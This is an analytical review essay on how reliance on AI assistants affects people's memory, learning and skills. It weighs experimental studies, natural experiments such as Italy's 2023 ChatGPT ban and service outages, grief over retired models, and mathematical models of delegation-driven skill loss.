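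Students who had never had reminders responded correctly to 29% of the cue words. Those who had been sure of a reminder but didn't get one responded correctly to 15%, and those who had expected a 50% chance of one to 21%. The students who were sure of a reminder also reported thinking about the cue words less often while they waited for them. The difference between 15% and 29% is only just statistically significant, and Dupre and Ball call it suggestive.

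When the reminders appeared, students got about 75% right, so they gained much more from a working reminder than they lost from a missing one. On these figures, someone who relies completely on reminders would still remember more overall than someone without them, even if only a quarter arrived. That may be acceptable for remembering birthdays, but not for taking heart tablets.

People can also struggle to remember text that an AI helped them write. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or alone. In the first session, 83% of those who used the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. Other researchers have since documented problems with the study's analysis and reporting. The finding is also not very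 surprising, since few people memorise sentences they didn't compose.

### Practising with reminders

Missing practice may make someone do worse on every similar task afterwards, which is a broader loss than forgetting one saved list. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes experiments in which Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm looked for this effect. Students worked through a long series of words and pressed the space bar when they saw either of two kinds, such as words with three syllables. In one condition, one of the two kinds always appeared in bold type as a reminder. The students then did the task again without reminders. They knew this before they began, so they could prepare, unlike the people who lost their lists.

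The figures come from *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks* (Fellers, 2024), a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiments. Each student did the task both with and without reminders, using different words. They caught 93% of the special words in bold. In the second part, they caught 24% of the kind that had previously been in bold, compared with 39% when they had never had reminders for it. In a later experiment with 280 students, some of the reminders also included an instruction to press the space bar. Those students caught 27% afterwards, compared with 37% without earlier reminders.

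The dissertation also includes a harder version of the experiment that Setionago does not mention. Students watched for four kinds of word, two of them in bold. Once the bold was removed, they caught 26% of the words that used to be in bold and 29% of the words that they had always had to spot themselves, a difference that could easily be chance. Fellers suggests that the complicated instructions led students to keep watching for all four kinds. If so, they still got practice despite the reminders.

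It is not clear that anyone learned much, though Setionago's report presents the result as a loss of learning. Students who had no reminders caught about half of the special words in the first part and 39% or fewer in the second, when the words came up half as often. Practice may have helped them, but they did no better than when they started. Perhaps the students who had reminders got used to looking for bold type and were slow to drop the habit. That would be a much smaller problem than failing to develop a memory skill, and it might go away after a few minutes.

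### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

An AI assistant can take over much more of a task than a reminder can. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and moving on to problems with several steps. About half, chosen at random, had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It had already been given each problem and the solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the assistant was removed, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

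The second experiment used similar problems. The third used reading questions like those on the SAT, the US college entrance exam, with five before the assistant disappeared and three after. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
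| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments, but the gap in the first is probably too large because the comparison group lost its weakest members. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

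Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. They excluded people who solved none of them, and this time the groups lost similar shares, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the AI, in case the change of screen itself put people off. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. It was about the same among people who had solved all three easy fractions.

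The instructions may explain part of the remaining difference. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged the comparison group to use pen and paper and take their time, but did not give this advice to the people with AI. Someone who has worked on paper for ten minutes will probably keep using it for the last three problems, which would help because fractions with several steps are hard to do in one's head.

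Skipped problems also count as unsolved, so some of the gap reflects people who didn't try. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%. In the first experiment, the figures were about 71% and 83%.

The evidence that AI made people give up is mixed. People who had used it skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, but exclusions were uneven in the first. In the second, which was the largest, the difference in skip rates (10% versus 7%) could easily be chance. The reading experiment also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, which is reasonable because nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

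Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers within seconds come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder than before. They also think people may never find out what they are capable of. The experiments tested neither explanation. Participants faced no penalty for skipping, while someone with a tax return to file has more reason to keep going. Still, the pattern resembles the avoidance that Ward and Lynch found in people who had long let their partners handle the finances.

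Performance also varied with how people had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, 27% said they asked for hints or explanations, and 12% said they did not use it. After it was taken away, the people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who had never had the assistant.

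People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the results don't show that asking for hints protects them. Those who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the last three problems, against 77% in the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. Only 37 people ignored it, but they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, in ways that the three easy problems didn't reveal. The hint-seekers may also have been different from the start.

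### Learning with ChatGPT

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 in high-school mathematics classes, a setting closer to ordinary schooling than fifteen minutes of fractions for a small payment. Some classes practised without AI. Others used either GPT Base, which helped without restrictions, or GPT Tutor, which guided students through the problems. A few minutes after practising, all the students took an exam without AI, on problems that matched the ones they had practised.

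With GPT Base, practice scores were 14 points out of 100 higher than in the classes without AI, but exam scores were 5 points lower. With GPT Tutor, practice scores were 36 points higher, and exam scores were almost the same as in the classes without AI. The 5-point loss is among the most cited evidence that AI can harm learning.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* and found weaker evidence for that loss than there had seemed to be. The study's 2,848 sets of results come from only 44 classrooms. Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so if a teacher had a bad week, the whole class might do badly. The original analysis allowed for this, but its method can understate the uncertainty when there are so few classrooms. Six of the 13 GPT Base classes also had teachers with no class in either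 of the other groups, so nobody can compare those teachers' results with and without the AI.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used two methods designed for small numbers of classrooms and found that the loss from GPT Base could be due to chance (p = 0.11 and 0.10). The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5. When they removed the adjustment for differences between teachers, the estimated loss shrank from 5 points to 2.

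This does not show that unrestricted AI is harmless, since the loss could be as large as 12 points, which is worse than the original estimate. The gains during practice also held up under every method. The result for GPT Tutor may be the most instructive, because practice scores alone would have made the lesson look like a great success. Students who used it did far better than the others during practice but no better a few minutes later without it, with a plausible range of 4 points worse to 3 points better.

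Most of these tests came within minutes. *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial with a much longer delay. André Barcaui had 120 business students in Brazil spend up to two weeks researching a topic in artificial intelligence and then give a ten-minute talk on it. Half of them, chosen at random, used ChatGPT, and the others used course notes, databases and ordinary search engines. Forty-five days after the study period, Barcaui gave them a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a difference of about two questions.

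Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though the dropout was similar in both groups. The students with ChatGPT had also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours against 5.8. According to Dolan, they still did worse after Barcaui adjusted for this, which suggests that they learned less per hour. That is hard to establish, because the students chose how long to work, and someone who spends six hours on an assignment despite having ChatGPT may be an unusual student. Some might also think that saving two and a half hours was worth getting two fewer questions right on a surprise test.

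Programmers have to learn new tools throughout their careers, so missing out on practice could matter a lot to them. Liu and colleagues cite *How AI impacts skill formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) among the studies that raise this concern, but note that its sample was small.

People can also learn an AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a medical-training experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which an AI gave good advice on most cases but was consistently wrong about one kind. When the trainees later worked alone, they got 26% of that kind wrong, compared with 1% for people who had trained without the AI. On new, ambiguous cases, they chose the answer that matched the AI's error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other group. On the remaining cases they made almost no errors, slightly fewer than the other group, so they would have done very well on an exam that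 left out the kind the AI got wrong.

### Skills people already had

None of these experiments is a good test of whether people lose skills. The adults in the fractions experiments had learned their arithmetic years before, and they are unlikely to have lost it in 15 minutes. To see a skill fade, researchers would need to study people who were good at something and then relied on AI for months or years.

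The best-known study of this kind, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), measured how often experienced doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. If they really had become worse at spotting adenomas, they would be missing them in about 6 more patients out of every 100.

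Margondai and colleagues set out the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking as they withdrew the instrument. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost their skill. Because the study was observational, other changes in the clinics around the same time could have affected the results. A stronger study would also follow similar doctors who never got the AI, over the same months.

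An earlier randomised trial found that AI of this type did not improve detection, which also raises some doubt about whether it helps. The doctors could still have come to rely on it, because people can trust a tool that does little for them. But it would be odd to attribute a fall in their skill to the AI having done the work well.

Pilots have worked with automation for longer than people have worked with AI assistants. According to Margondai and colleagues, research has found that pilots' hands-on flying skills hold up fairly well, but that they lose more of their ability to keep track of what is going on, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. This suggests that people who hand work to an AI assistant might keep the routine parts of a skill, such as formatting a letter, but lose the ability to notice that the letter makes a bad argument, though nobody has shown this.

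Dahmani and Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory and that it declined faster over three years, a longer period than any of the AI experiments covered. GPS may not have caused their difficulties, since people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use it.

In the experiments with AI, participants used it for two weeks at most and took the final test no more than two months later. None of the experiments followed people through months of ordinary use. A small effect that appears after 15 minutes might build up over years, or it might disappear after an hour of practice. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot determine which.

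### When help leaves people better off

Corbett and Tangen (2026) recruited 375 people who strongly believed something false about psychology. Some discussed the belief with an AI that tailored its arguments to them. Others read a textbook-style passage or talked to an AI about something unrelated. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed the false belief rated it 37 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who had talked about something else. Two months later, the difference was 21 points. The advantage over the textbook passage was smaller, about 10 points at first and 8 after two months, and the later figure is less certain.

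The benefit over the unrelated conversation shrank by nearly half, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimated that most of the narrowing came from the comparison group. Belief had risen by only 6 points among people who had discussed the false claim, and had fallen by 10 among those who hadn't. Some of that fall may have been a statistical effect, because the researchers had picked each person's most strongly held false belief, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme the next time someone asks.

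This AI was meant to teach people, whereas the answer-seekers in the fractions experiment had an AI do the work for them. But an AI that does part of the work can also teach. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues, which found that people who had practised writing with AI wrote better afterwards without it. This contradicts the idea that AI help always deprives people of practice they needed. One possible reason for the improvement is that a good draft also serves as an example. Somebody who sees how an assistant reorganises a rambling letter may organise the next one better, while the answer to a fraction problem shows little about how to solve another.

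Small changes in the help people get may also affect how they perform without it. In an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, people made diagnostic decisions with AI support, and some also learned after each case whether they had been right. Once the AI was removed, those who had received this feedback answered 56% of the cases that depended on an undisclosed rule correctly, compared with 48% for those who had received only advice. But the correct answer to all of those cases was "yes", so the feedback may have made people more inclined to answer "yes". The feedback group did a little worse on the other cases, and overall the groups were about equally accurate.

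There is more evidence on older technologies, and much of it is reassuring. Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Perhaps learning to use new devices keeps people's minds active, or reminders and video calls help them stay independent and in touch. But people whose memory is failing may also give up phones and computers they can no longer manage, and people with more money and education tend to own more devices. Similar differences made it hard to compare widows with married women. The result is evidence against the fear that technology in general harms the mind, but it doesn't show how an AI assistant will affect someone's letter-writing.

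The evidence on calculators is closer to the question, because students used them for a skill they were supposed to be learning. Two meta-analyses, one by Hembree and Dessart of 79 classroom studies and one by Ellington of 54, found that students who used calculators improved at both calculation and problem-solving. Barcaui, however, told Dolan that constant calculator use had reduced people's mental arithmetic. The students in the studies had teachers who could decide when to put the calculators away, so the results may not apply to someone using a calculator alone at home.

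Margondai and colleagues think generative AI could turn out differently from calculators, though they present this as a hypothesis with little evidence so far. A student with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to divide and whether the answer makes sense, while a student with an AI assistant can paste in the whole question.

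## How are AI assistants lost, and what goes with them?

In most of the experiments, researchers took away an assistant that people had used for less than an hour. Outside the laboratory, people lose assistants they have relied on for months or years. A service may fail for a morning, a company may close an account or a whole product, a new model may replace an old one, or a government or employer may forbid the tool. Users may lose the assistant's general ability, the personal information it stored about them, or the tone and habits of conversation they had grown used to.

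| How the assistant goes | General ability | Personal store | Familiar manner | What another assistant can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | Gone for minutes or hours | Out of reach, then back | Back with the service | General ability, if the other service still works |
| Price rise or closed account | Gone | At risk, especially if the closure is sudden | Gone | General ability, and whatever the user copied out |
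| New model in the same product | Usually kept or improved | Usually kept | Changed | A rough imitation of the manner |
| Product shut down | Gone | Gone unless the user saved a copy | Gone | General ability, and the saved copy |
| Ban by a government or employer | Gone | Out of reach, perhaps for good | Gone | General ability, if the ban covers only one product |

### A morning without ChatGPT

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at about the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, and some Grok services had problems for three and a half hours. Users normally lose only time in an outage like this, because their stored data stays intact.

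They can usually save some of that time by switching to another assistant, but that morning the obvious alternatives were failing too. This is unusual, as Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The companies have not confirmed a common cause. But the company behind Grok said that a failure at its Memphis computing centre had also affected other firms that use it, and a second assistant is a poor backup if it runs on the same machines as the first.

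Outages also seem to be getting more common. The network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of problem reports. Four services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Ookla*. Claude had 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT had two, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But Claude had drawn almost no reports in early 2025, and a service that is gaining users quickly will pass ten times its own median more easily, so part of the increase probably reflects Claude's growing popularity.

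Stock exchanges record the time of every trade, so researchers can see what investors do while ChatGPT is down, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) did in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages in 2023. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compares small investors' trading during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. The number of trades was 6.3% lower during the outages.

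Surveys suggest that a little over 40% of small investors use generative AI for investment decisions. If those investors normally trade as much as the rest, their trades must have fallen by about 15%. That is a substantial drop, but some of the trades may only have been delayed. The records can't show whether people were unable to decide without ChatGPT or preferred to wait for it.

Xiaoxue He also found signs that investors disagreed more about each stock during ChatGPT outages, and prices were about 9% less volatile. One explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar ideas at the same time. If so, an outage can make the market steadier even though it inconveniences each of them.

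### Four days without AI

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to work without language models for four days. The participants kept a diary of the moments when they wanted to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

Several people put work off until the four days were over. Others lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, sent them uncorrected. People also misjudged how long tasks would take. An English teacher found that looking for materials took so much longer that she had to rearrange her schedule or work late.

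Many of them disliked asking other people for help because they thought it would be a burden. When they had to ask, some found the answers better than the AI's. Several also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

All ten thought that using AI had held back their skills. One junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues argue that most of the difficulties came from work habits built around an assistant that is always there, and should not count as a loss of skill. The study can't settle this, because nobody tested how well the participants worked before they had AI or during the four days. In any case, the skill would have faded, or failed to develop, while they still had the assistant, so taking it away would only reveal the problem.

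The participants had also volunteered and could choose a quiet week. One student said she would not have taken part with a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People who lose an assistant without warning may well find the loss harder.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI shut out users in Italy until 28 April. This was a natural experiment, because one group of people lost the tool for reasons unrelated to their work. Researchers could then compare Italian programmers with programmers in neighbouring countries who still had access.

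Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared 88,022 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share and work on code, in Italy, France and Portugal. They measured output by counting the projects people started and the changes they made or proposed to code. During the ban, Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others. It was back to normal in the four weeks afterwards.

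Compared with the week before the ban, output was about 8% lower in the first week, 3% lower in the second, 1% lower in the third and 7% lower in the fourth. Only the first week's drop is clearly distinguishable from chance. Programmers may have begun to adapt before the ban ended, but the larger drop in the fourth week doesn't fit that explanation.

Nearly all the harm was to newcomers. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, while more experienced users showed no significant change. The evidence that the setback lasted is weak. Bonabi and colleagues say that the newcomers had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, and call this a lasting disruption, but by then the newcomers' output was no longer statistically significantly different from its level before the ban.

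Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about inexperienced programmers from the same ban. They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the first four after. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on output, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, mainly in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

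The two studies define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, which could include people with six years of practice. They also mainly recorded whether a person had produced anything that day, so someone who made two changes instead of ten would look unaffected. That can't be the whole explanation, because they got broadly similar results when they counted every action. The first days of the ban also led up to Easter, when work is harder to measure, though both studies tried to allow for this.

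Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down with wrong answers they couldn't recognise. They cite a study in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong. Their explanation is plausible for early 2023, but assistants now write much better code, so beginners would probably lose more from a ban today.

An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days. Output here meant the chance of publishing a new release of a program, which was only about 2.4% on an average day. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and the other measures of output did not change significantly. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is best ignored.

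Investors seem to have expected the ban to do serious damage. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares of less exposed firms. The gap reflects what investors feared, and the firms may have coped better than investors expected.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a poor guide to the effects of losing an assistant in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, so nobody had relied on it for long, and it could not yet save facts about its users. Many people also seem to have got around the ban, since Italian searches for software that hides a user's location jumped. The studies therefore measure the effects of partly losing a general-purpose tool that people had managed without the previous autumn.

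### Grief for a model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Users kept their accounts, saved facts and old conversations, and the new model was generally more capable, but many were upset. They called the new models "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and the protest was so strong that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so in February.

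*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that many users wrote about GPT-4o as a particular individual who had died. One was "in full grief mode", and another regretted not getting to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese and English after the first switch, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Other users complained only that the new model reasoned badly or performed unevenly.

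These comments show that some people grieved, but not how many, since people who were upset had more reason to post than those who didn't notice the change. It is also unclear what they missed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* disputes the idea that the newer models were less empathic. Users may still have missed something real, such as a way of joking or a turn of phrase, that a test of empathy doesn't measure.

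Something similar had happened in February 2023, when the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role-play. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else overnight. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that users who thought the companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. The company later restored the feature for existing users, but most people who lose a companion have no way to get it back.

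When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users lost the companion and the service together. Jaime Banks surveyed them for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024) and found reactions ranging from indifference to mourning as if for a person. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

A person can grieve for an assistant without losing any information or skill. A man whose assistant greets him differently after an update may be miserable for weeks, though it still has his appointments on record and he can still write his own letters. Another user may lose two years of useful notes and feel only annoyance. Grief might affect someone's concentration for a while, as it does after a bereavement, but these studies recorded how people felt and did not test their memory or thinking.

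### Closed accounts and closed products

People who can no longer afford an assistant usually have time to copy what they need before they leave. A company that closes someone's account may not give them that chance. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account after its software flagged photographs of his young son as possible abuse. He had taken the photographs to show a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to reopen the account, and he lost his emails, contacts, photographs and phone number.

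That case involved no AI assistant, but an assistant connected to someone's email and calendar could disappear in the same way. Another service could immediately offer the man a new address and plenty of storage, but not his old messages.

When a product shuts down, everyone who uses it loses the assistant at once. Humane sold a small wearable assistant called the AI Pin, which people could talk to and use to take notes and photographs. In February 2025, it announced that the pins would stop working in ten days and that it would then delete the customer data on its servers. Owners who didn't download their notes in time lost them along with the device.

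### Government agencies and Claude

A government can also ban an assistant from its own offices, as the US military did with Claude. Claude's maker, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). By June, parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

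Very little is known about how the agencies and their contractors coped, and nobody seems to have published figures on what staff used instead, how long the change took or which work suffered. The Italian results are a poor substitute because they mostly describe individuals working on public projects with a tool they had barely got used to.

An organisation can often replace an assistant's general ability by buying another company's model. The instructions, tests and connections to internal systems that staff have built around the old model may be harder to replace. These are the organisation's equivalent of a personal store, and some may work badly with a different model. Staff also have to learn what the new assistant gets wrong. Teams that lose someone in a critical role find it harder to make a new plan, and an assistant could come to fill such a role without anyone deciding that it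 should.

The agencies also had trouble knowing whether the loss was permanent. In August, a federal judge called the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). A week later, a Pentagon official said the designation still stood, though the commerce secretary had suggested that Anthropic and the president were getting on well (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). In late September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision. A manager who expects Claude back next month has little reason to rebuild everything around another model, but will have wasted that time if Claude doesn't return.

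Ordinary customers had a shorter interruption that summer. In June, Anthropic disabled two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone after the government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July, the government was preparing to lift the controls, and Kelley and DiMolfetta expected both models to return (2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). Customers presumably kept their accounts and could use weaker models in the meantime.

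Large organisations can prepare for such losses more easily than individuals can. Cheng told Lee that big financial institutions usually have several AI tools, so the failure of one would not stop them trading. Having several tools protects their access to AI help, but they could still lose the information stored in a banned or broken service unless they also keep it somewhere that service doesn't control.

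### What a new assistant can't supply

Suppose the tenant with the leaking roof loses the assistant she has used for two years. Another one can explain her lease within a minute. She can tell it about her flat and her preferences in an afternoon, and she can give it the lease and the landlord's emails because she has copies. She can ask it to be as blunt or cheerful as the old one, but if she was fond of the old one, an imitation may not satisfy her.

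But the landlord once promised by phone to repair the roof before winter, and she mentioned it to the assistant that evening. The assistant held the only record of the promise and was the only thing likely to remind her of it. If she has forgotten the call and the old conversations are gone, the new assistant can't tell her about it, and she may not know there is anything to look for.

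## Can reliance become hard to reverse?

A person can usually relearn a neglected skill, whereas a deleted record of a phone call is gone for good. Reliance on an assistant could still be hard to reverse if people never had a reason to start practising again, and a feedback loop might remove that reason. Someone who gives an assistant more of their letters to write gets less practice, so their own letters get worse. The assistant's letters then look better by comparison, and the person hands over more of them. None of these decisions has to be obviously bad, because the assistant may really write each letter better than the person would.

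In 2026, two groups of researchers modeled this loop mathematically. In both models, people can end up with almost no skill of their own. The models differ in how easily those people could recover if the AI went away.

### The loop as two equations

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) track two quantities as a person does many similar tasks: the person's skill, s, and delegation, p, the share of tasks the person hands to the AI. Skill runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible unaided performance. The AI's skill, a, is on the same scale.

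Change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which grows with the share of tasks the person still does (1 − p) and with how far their skill is from perfect (1 − s). The second term is forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks they hand over and with how much skill they have. Δ sets how strong forgetting is relative to learning. The s(1 − s) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1 by slowing all change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor for mathematical reasons and don't present it as a fact about how people learn.

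Change in delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The expression in square brackets compares the person's error with the AI's, where each error is the squared distance from a perfect skill of 1. If the person's skill is 0.6 and the AI's is 0.8, the errors are 0.16 and 0.04, so the person delegates more. If the person is better than the AI, they delegate less. κ sets how quickly they respond, and p(1 − p) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

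People in this model react only to how well the work turns out. They don't look ahead, unlike the wives in Hsu's model, who learn about money before the time they expect to be widowed.

### Less practice without a trap

Suppose first that an employer fixes the share of letters that staff give to the AI. Delegation can't change, so only the first equation matters. Skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

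s = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)

Someone who never delegates their letters eventually reaches a skill of 1. With Δ = 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in most of their illustrations, someone who delegates 20% of their letters ends up at 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67, and someone who delegates half ends up at 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33.

But people in this model can regain the skill they lose. Beginners and experts who delegate the same share end up with the same skill, and if the employer cuts the share from 50% back to 20%, skill rises from 0.33 to 0.67. Lack of practice lowers skill, but the loss becomes hard to reverse only when the second equation is added.

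### Two outcomes and the boundary between them

When people choose how much to delegate, the model has two stable outcomes. Either the person has full skill and delegates nothing, or they delegate everything and have no skill left. Which outcome they reach depends on where they start.

A small difference in how much people delegate can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose two colleagues and an AI all write letters equally well, with a skill of 0.5. One colleague gives the AI 30% of her letters. At that rate, her skill drifts up towards 0.54, so she becomes slightly better than the AI, starts to delegate less, and improves further with the extra practice. The other gives it 40%. His skill drifts down towards 0.43, so the AI becomes the better writer and he delegates more.

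The boundary between them is at one third. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegated exactly a third of their letters would stay level with the AI and have no reason to change. Mathematicians call this balance point a saddle, and almost any small change sends the person towards one outcome or the other. Its position is

s = a and p = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a + Δa)

For an AI skill of 0.5, this gives p = 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. For an AI skill of 0.8, it gives 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or 11%. Even someone as skilled as the better AI can safely delegate only about a ninth of their work. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the safe share is never higher for people with less skill.

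Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates a fifth of their letters is below the boundary with the weaker AI and eventually reaches full skill. With the stronger AI, the same starting skill and rate of delegation put them above the boundary, and they eventually lose all their skill.

The problem can also stay hidden for longer with a better AI. In the model, any advantage from using AI is gone by the time the person would have matched the AI's skill through practice alone. For someone who starts with a skill of 0.4, catching up this way takes about seven times as long if the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

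Huang and Vishnoi also tried several variations. If people overestimate the AI, more of them end up dependent. That could matter in practice, since participants in the experiment with law school admission problems overestimated ChatGPT. If people learn something by reading what the AI produces, the worst outcome is less severe. When this learning is as strong as forgetting, people who delegate everything still end up half as skilled as the AI.

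### A stronger claim

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a similar loop but argue that dependence can become practically irreversible, even if the AI disappears. With the same letters for skill, delegation and the AI's ability, their equations are

Change in skill = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

Change in delegation = p(1 − p) × [γ(a − s) + δp]

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others around them delegate (δ).

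The claim of irreversibility comes from the term (s + ε) in the first equation. Because of this term, people learn in proportion to the skill they still have, much as a student needs algebra to learn calculus. Someone with no skill left can learn only through ε, a small allowance for teaching from scratch, which Park and colleagues normally set at 0.01.

Huang and Vishnoi's equation also makes learning slow when skill is close to zero, though they attach no importance to this. The model in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) lacks this feature. In that model, the gain from a task depends on how much the person has left to learn, so someone with little skill gains the most. Whether a lost skill is hard to regain in these models therefore depends partly on the choice of learning equation.

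Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. The people started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. When the AI's ability was below 0.80, their skill stayed above 0.80. Their skill fell to 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, to 0.16 when it was 0.90, and to 0.05 when it was 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold for this decline at an AI ability of about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 with other settings.

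The equations allow both outcomes for any AI ability below 1, as Huang and Vishnoi's do, and have no special point at 0.85. The threshold appears in the simulation because random ups and downs push people across the boundary. It presumably also depends on their starting skill and delegation. Beginners who already delegate half their work might cross the boundary with a much weaker AI.

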